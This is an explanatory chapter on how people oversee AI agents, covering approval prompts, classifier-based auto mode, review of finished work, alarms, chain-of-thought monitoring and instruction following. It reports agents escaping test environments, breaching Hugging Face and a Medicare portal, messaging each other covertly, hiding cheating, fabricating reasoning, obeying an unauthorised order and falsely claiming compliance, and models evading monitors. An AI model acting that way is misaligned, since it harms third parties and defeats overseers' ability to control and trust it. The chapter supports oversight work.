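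The reason shown in an approval prompt should not come only from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can calmly explain a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the prompt show the harness's own warning before the agent's explanation. It also considers allowing quick approval only for requests without a warning, and letting a locked phone refuse requests but not approve them. Both measures would slow approval most when the risk is greatest.

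### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code's *auto mode* leaves routine decisions to the classifier. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, actions that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. The classifier evaluates all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

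The original classifier had a fast first stage that leaned towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecked whatever the first had flagged. On Anthropic's test data, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Asking a person to review the actions on which the two stages disagree would add many prompts and rarely catch a dangerous action. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. The first stage would flag about 850 harmless actions, and the second would clear about 810 of these, along with about one dangerous action. The user would therefore see about 811 extra prompts, about one of them for a dangerous action. At the testers' detection rate, she would catch it about one time in seven.

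In auto mode, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting anyone.

Yan's automated review shows why it matters whether the model or the user makes the final decision. The model referred every case of overreach to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three necessary actions. To block fewer necessary actions, a designer can have the classifier block clear violations itself and ask the user only when her intention is unclear, since only she can say what she meant. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were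 ambiguous.

Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, so many users will see far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can arrange this by writing "ask" rules for the commands that make such changes, because these rules bring up a prompt even in auto mode.

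## Reviewing finished work

When an agent rarely asks for permission, its user has to find its mistakes after the work is done. She can check the result, read the record of the agent's steps, or test the result on cases where she knows the right answer. With the mail agent, she might look through the folders, read the log of deletions, or check that the court notice is still there.

If the agent crashes or empties a folder, the reviewer knows something is wrong and can look for the cause. A *silent defect* is an error in work that looks complete and passes the visible checks, so the reviewer has no reason to look for it.

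### A missing refund

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find such defects. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions, for a total of 216 tasks. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed the supplied checks in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

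In one task, an agent had to write code that calculated each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The other 43 got through for different reasons:

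| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a check aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
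| Fixed it another way | 2 |

Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking, but in 29 of the 43 cases they had not examined any particular requirement.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Skill also mattered, with the six beginners fixing 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

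### Confidence, time and sensors

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed.

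Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code. Spending longer also doesn't help reviewers who check the wrong thing. Participants spent more time on the timetable task than on the refund task (8.7 minutes versus 6.1), but they almost always missed the timetable defect.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect rested their eyes on fewer points per minute (147 versus 167). But among the 16 people with one success and one miss, the pattern reversed, so gaze was not a reliable sign of careful review. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from misses either, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

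On tasks where participants fixed the defect, they weren't typing 62% of the time, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, though the keyboard data isn't enough to confirm this. An employer who measured diligence by keystrokes could easily rank the most careful reviewers last.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

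The second group contained only six people, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that participants fixed 40% of all silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 rather than 13. If the extra fix came from the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Participants fixed silent defects at about the same rate before any visible failure in the round (39%) as after one.

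Halfway through the session, participants saw which of their first three solutions were correct. Their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but were better at recognising what their checks revealed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. People rarely get this feedback in ordinary work, because nobody tells them about a silent defect until it causes trouble.

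The study may overstate how well people catch defects at work, where far fewer than one task in three is likely to contain a hidden defect. But some participants said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, which could bias the results the other way.

### Finding the step that went wrong

People sometimes can't tell from the result alone whether an agent did the work properly. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

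A reviewer reading such a record needs to find where the agent first went wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has reviewers look for the "first consequential error", which is the first action, omission or unsupported assumption that clearly hurt the agent's chances of success. The mail agent made this error when it assumed that all automated senders are advertisers, before it wrongly deleted any messages, so restoring one message would not correct it.

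People tend to skim the whole record, then return to the start and compare each description with its screenshot, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). Some participants overlooked the original error because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later.

Even careful readers disagree about which steps are wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently examined 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs and had to give evidence for every error they marked. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An ordinary user has a harder job because she doesn't know whether the run failed.

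A better display might make the record easier to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display of plans, steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

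The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished run:

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up ticket prices without showing that it guessed one of them.

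For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to highlighted evidence in the full record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the plain record, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. They found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds against 271), but when they missed an error, they were more confident (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6). The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if that was false. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

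Workflow diagrams seem to expose some errors better than others. In an experiment described in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw a completed run as a diagram remembered more of its main steps than people who saw it as a chat. The diagram showed that an agent had read a set of existing reviews but never used them to filter out old ones. It was less clearly helpful when an agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location, because the steps looked fine.

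Software can also search the record. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out what constraints a run should satisfy, checks each step against them and logs violations with evidence. The tool was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. Because it starts from a run that has already failed, it helps more with diagnosing a known problem than with finding one nobody has noticed.

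### Shortcuts in everyday review

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight, and rarely watched their agents live. They found agents' code slow to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. Each time they asked for a fix, they felt they had to read everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

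How much code the developers read depended on what it was for. One approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing prototypes less closely is a sensible way to save effort, as long as they aren't later turned into the product.

Other shortcuts were riskier. Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though tests can miss silent defects. They also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, which misses errors that look normal.

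Developers trusted agents' work most in areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can easily make the same mistake, especially if the request was ambiguous.

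Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make these shortcuts more tempting.

### When review makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results when the person was better alone and worsened them when the AI was.

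*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, estimates the shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The agents select the studies and extract the numbers with little human involvement, so the accuracy of the newer figure depends on how well they did both.

The same reviewer can improve the results of a less accurate agent and worsen those of a more accurate one. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the plain record caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and apparently rejected two of 24 right ones. Suppose a reviewer with those rates corrects every error she catches and replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one. If the agent is right half the time, her review raises the share of correct results to 73%. If it is right 90% of the time, she lowers the share to 88%.

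People should still review the work of good agents. A rejected answer may be accepted on a second look, and catching one serious error can matter more than spoiling several routine results. The experiments in the meta-analyses also compare average performance, so they provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch a rare disaster. But a reviewer who changes an accurate agent's work should have evidence that it is wrong, not just a feeling.

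*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with an AI system. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the system's responses. They usually identified these, and they made fewer errors overall when working with the system. Some hallucinations were easy to check, such as a mention of a heart feature that was not in the scan report. The 6.5% can't include hallucinations that no cardiologist noticed.

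Doctors do much worse when they have only their own judgement to check a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

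A randomised simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training made radiology residents less prone to automation bias. It included only about 20 residents, who judged written cases rather than images, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer therefore needs knowledge of the subject and a practical way to check the answer.

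### What helps

The best-supported remedy is to test the work independently of the agent. In the silent-defect study, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 26 of them. This doesn't prove that testing caused the success, because better programmers probably also wrote better tests.

An agent can write tests too, but if it has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake. The user should therefore work out by hand, from her original request, what at least one example of each requirement should produce. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and when he tried it himself, the code failed.

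Reviewers can also check for a property that any correct result must have. When an agent analyses how a fly walks, the lead researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited plots the positions of its left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the curves don't, he knows immediately that something is wrong. Smaller errors can go unnoticed in the plot, however. Python numbers list items from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the curves still look right. Running the analysis on a recording with a known movement at a known frame would expose the shift.

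Putting evidence beside each claim has weaker support. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it helped participants find errors faster but not more often, and made them more confident when they missed errors. The evidence should at least come from the original source. A user can discover that a price is missing by following a link to the aquarium's price page, but not by reading a highlighted sentence in which the agent states the price. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is often inaccurate or incomplete, even when coherent.

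A reviewer could also commit to her own judgement before seeing the agent's answer. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", a group of methods that make people think before or while they get help from an AI system. Dissanayake and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research on these methods, but neither group tested them, so their value for reviewing an agent's finished work is still uncertain. Judging everything first would mean doing the whole job herself, but a rough estimate takes little time. If she expects a member's bill to be about $400 and the agent's total is $650, she has a reason to look for a missing refund, though she probably still wouldn't notice a missing refund of $10.

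## Watching live signals and alarms

A supervisor who watches the system while it runs has a chance to stop it or take over before it sends, say, an email it shouldn't. Reviewing finished work comes too late to prevent that.

| Signal | What the mail user might see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A line for each message the agent deletes | The reason for each deletion |
| Performance measure | 120 messages sorted per minute | Wrong deletions at a steady pace |
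| Alarm | A warning when the agent deletes mail from someone the user has replied to | A court notice, which nobody replies to |
| Stated confidence | "97% sure this is advertising" | Errors the agent is confident about |
| Written reasoning | "Automated senders are advertisers, so I'll delete these" | Influences the agent doesn't write down |

Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the agent is right. The user can test this by checking 200 decisions that the agent marked "90% sure". About 20 should be wrong. If 60 are, the figure is too unreliable to use. The agent may also stop and ask when it is unsure, but misunderstanding "advertising" would not make it unsure.

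### How attention falls during a watch

In the Second World War, operators of airborne radar in the British air force were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research that followed, dates the psychologist Norman Mackworth's commission to find out why to 1943.<br>

Mackworth built a test that copied the monotony of a radar operator's job. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, about one per second. Occasionally it made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. Sessions typically lasted two hours, but performance fell noticeably within the first half-hour. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency in that time, and the air force shortened their shifts. Mackworth thought of vigilance as a readiness to perceive and respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* quotes a definition in which a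 person need not be conscious of this readiness, so trying harder is an unreliable remedy.

Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its causes. The review *The vigilance decrement* finds that researchers largely agree on what vigilance is, but not on how changes in it affect people's ability to detect signals. *Beyond detection rate* attributes part of the difficulty to the many experiments that report only a detection rate, which doesn't show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

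Suppose a supervisor begins her watch catching 85% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.7. An hour later she catches 75%. If her false-alarm rate is still 5%, her d′ has dropped to 2.3 and she probably needs a rest. If her false-alarm rate has fallen to 2%, her d′ is still about 2.7. She has only become more reluctant to raise the alarm, perhaps because she has learned that errors are rare, and a break may not change that.

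Network-security analysts do similar work today. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them sifting through long lists of mostly false alerts, a monotonous job that demands sustained attention. An agent's log is more varied than Mackworth's dial but harder to understand, so his percentages may not apply to it. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited is still a sensible maximum for watching a quiet log. Some laboratories put sensors on the supervisor to detect when her attention lapses, but it is simpler to have software watch the log and alert her when something looks wrong.

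### When most alarms are false

Software doesn't get bored, but it does raise false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Of the roughly 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% are real. Checking them all at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, more than four people's working days. One supervisor working eight hours can check 240. If she checks them in no particular order, she reaches only two or three of the real ones, so the company's effective detection rate is about 23%, even though the monitor's is 95%.

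The company can raise the monitor's threshold so that it alerts only on stronger evidence. By the formulas given earlier, this monitor has a d′ of about 4.0, and the table uses that value to calculate how many harmful actions it would miss at each threshold. The company can also send the alerts through a second filter. The last row assumes this filter passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

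| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Time to check | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 34 h | 0.5 |
| Threshold raised to 0.1% false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 3.6 h | 1.9 |
| Threshold raised to 0.01% false alarms | 6.0 | 10 | 37% | 32 min | 4.0 |
| Original monitor and second filter | 8.6 | 50 | 15% | 2 h | 1.4 |

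Raising the threshold to 0.1% saves about 30 hours of checking a day but lets through 1.4 more harmful actions a day. At $60 an hour, the change is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs less than about $1,300 on average. A company whose agents can delete a customer's database should pay for the extra checking.

The second filter looks better only because it is assumed to pass on just 5% of false alerts. The first monitor has already flagged every alert that reaches the filter, so a filter that uses a similar model and the same information might pass on half of the false ones. Checking would then take 17 hours. The company should therefore measure the filter on alerts from the first monitor, not on ordinary actions.

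These figures also assume that people recognise every real alert they check. Suppose they recognise only half the real ones when nearly all alerts are false, but 80% when one in seven is real. They would then stop about 4.8 harmful actions a day with the original monitor and about 6.8 with the filtered one, even though the filter discards some real alerts.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the layers of monitoring OpenAI now uses. First, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents can read the whole record before deciding whether to call a person. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes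 later, while the training run was still going.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive-care nurses have long worked with too many alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which each patient's equipment raised 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. Published estimates of how many matter seem to contradict one another:

| Measure | Share of alarms |
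|---|---|
| Valid | 70.8% |
| False | 15.3% |
| False or clinically insignificant | up to 85–99% |
| Actionable | less than 23% |
| Followed by a clinical response | 5–13% |

The first two figures come from research cited in *Coping strategies*. The third is from *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review. The fourth is from *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, which also gives the international standard's definition of an actionable alarm as one where staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. The last is from *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*.

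Much of the disagreement arises because people count different things. If a patient's oxygen level dips below the limit and recovers in a few seconds, the alarm is valid but nobody needs to do anything. A nurse who hears 40 alarms an hour and responds to 5 to 13% of them acts on one only every 12 to 30 minutes. A warning that a mail agent has deleted 100 messages in a minute can likewise be accurate every time without requiring the user to act. A designer should count how often an alert leads someone to do something useful.

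*Alarm fatigue* is the delayed, inadequate or missing response that develops when people hear too many such alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* attributes it to overload, which makes staff less sensitive to alarms, and to confusing alarms, which make them distrust the equipment. The loss of sensitivity is close to habituation, and fewer alarms should help. The distrust is a reasonable judgement about an unreliable device, and only a more accurate device will change it. Some staff silence alarms or reset them to unsafe ranges.

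The same paper cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. The count doesn't distinguish cases where nurses had stopped noticing alarms from cases where they were busy with another patient. Alarms also add to nurses' workload. Responding to them takes about 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue*.

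Many alarms clear within seconds, so a short delay before sounding them could remove a large share. But the delay also leaves people less time to respond. Waiting 15 seconds may be harmless for a brief dip in oxygen, but a mail agent deleting two messages a second would delete 30 more before the alarm sounded.

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) combined a questionnaire with video from a neonatal intensive care unit to see how staff actually respond to alarms. A company that runs AI agents can track its staff's responses without cameras by recording when each alert appeared, when someone opened it and what they did next. If the time to open an alert grows from week to week, the company has a problem even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

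### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. If the mail agent writes that all automated senders are advertisers, a monitor can raise an alert before the first deletion. A monitor with only the log would have to infer the mistake from a series of deletions that each look reasonable.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers may be able to detect a model's intent to misbehave by monitoring its written reasoning. They recommended using this alongside other safety methods, because it misses some misbehaviour and developers' choices could weaken it. When OpenAI investigated an attack by its own agents in July 2026, it found that the models had written openly about trying to hide that they had cheated.

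But a chain of thought is text the model writes, not a record of the calculations behind its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up justifications for those answers.

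An explanation can omit a hint without being entirely false. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a chain of thought reveals overall, but it does show that a monitor can't treat a factor's absence from the chain of thought as evidence that it didn't influence the model.

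A monitor can perform worse when it also reads a model's reasoning. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model checked records in which another had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed the violations in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records and the reason for the decline are unknown. The two models were closely related and may have shared blind spots, or a plausible explanation may have made a bad action look acceptable. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

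A designer can get some of the benefit without this risk by running the two checks separately and raising an alert if either finds a problem. The reasoning can then add alerts but never cancel one. In AISI's simulation, this rule would have kept misses at 19% or below. However, the false alarms from both checks would add up. With 100,000 actions a day, even an extra 0.5% means 500 more alerts a day.

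### Measurements of monitorability

AISI defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Published measurements have become less encouraging over 2026.

In March, OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about what to write in their chains of thought, and they mostly could not. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this as reassuring, because a model with little control over its chain of thought is less able to keep information out of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the new model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1%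 for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

The technical documentation for OpenAI's Astra model describes a "substantial" fall in monitorability across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as "deeply worried" by the trend.

OpenAI noted that the finding came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to avoid detection, so it reflects what Astra can do more than what Astra tends to do. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in other tests, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The comparison of flags is weaker evidence if the flags depended partly on the model's reasoning. A monitor that caught 90% of one model's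 violations and 45% of another's would flag the second model half as often even if both behaved equally badly.

Later evidence points the same way. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes using two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it writes. Models that predicted text better also reasoned better without writing, and some design changes had the same effect. Further training by trial and reward, or training on text from other models, could increase control over the text. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI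 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on AISI's own testing of models before release, similarly reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A company that set up its monitor for one model should measure the detection rate again before switching to another. It also needs signals that don't depend on the model's reports about itself, such as network records and logs the agent can't edit.

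### Two late discoveries

Even a good signal helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
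| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
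| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack before the two companies connected their investigations, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a report that stopping the attack took two days from detection. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible.

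On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the alarm worked and staff traced the activity to the test, but they judged that it could continue, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for incident response also had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

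OpenAI's monitors should notify people within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This rule would be unworkable with 1,000 false alerts a day, so it depends on keeping severe alerts rare.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded attack through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, and replaying a single attack can't show how many false alarms it raises on ordinary days.

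Discovery took much longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from government emails and messages:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
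| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the government announced it on 24 September. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

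An hourly check of the inbox would have shortened the delay by about a day and a half. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach and the 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it investigated, preferably directly to the agency's security staff.

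The Australian government did not detect the Medicare breach itself. Its investigation will examine why, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Services Australia learned of the breach only from an email, whereas Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and so could stop the attack on it without knowing whose agents were responsible.

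## Steering by instruction, correction and rating

A supervisor who keeps stopping an agent for the same mistake would do better to change what it is trying to do. She can give it a written *instruction* never to delete a message from a court. She can sort a hundred messages herself as a *demonstration*, or move a deleted message back as a *correction*. She can also give *ratings*, by scoring its work or choosing the better of two results. An instruction works only while it is in the text the model is reading. A rating usually doesn't affect the current task, but developers can train the model on many ratings, which changes it for everyone who uses it.

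### An instruction is a request

A language model reads an instruction as text, just as it reads emails, web pages and its own earlier steps. Nothing in the model checks each action against the instruction and blocks violations, so developers have to train models to obey. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, more than half of agentic tasks scored zero without such training because the model broke a standing instruction before its code was evaluated.

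Trained models still break rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks in simulated companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Software checked about 13 requirements per task, including that the agent had done nothing the handbook forbade. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials, and most leading configurations did so in less than 25%.

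An agent can follow most of the rules and still fail most trials. One that met each of 13 requirements 92.5% of the time would pass about 36% of trials (0.925¹³). Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top agents' scores, but the missed requirement was often an important control, such as an approval.

In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal under the handbook. A vice-president who wasn't one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial it searched for the authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a laboratory result that was one day too old, without opening the file, and reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly". A supervisor therefore shouldn't accept an agent's own claim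 that it complied. The test forbade agents to ask for clarification, so some might have done better if they could have consulted a person.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a task goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that models' accuracy in following a single instruction fell by more than 11% as a conversation grew longer, and by more than 40% when they had several to follow. Length alone causes some of this decline. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% on longer texts that still contained all the relevant information. Compaction, the summarising that seems to have removed Summer Yue's instruction to her mail agent, is also routine in long tasks and often happens well before the model's context window is full. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) isolates the case where an agent finishes its task after an earlier safety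 rule has stopped affecting what it does, a failure that a user who checks only that the job is done won't notice.

An agent can copy bad behavior from the record it works from. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents in a stock-trading simulation kept to their assigned goal well under pressure, but often drifted from it when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had done so. It may therefore be safer to give a new agent the original instruction and the current files than to give it its predecessor's whole history.

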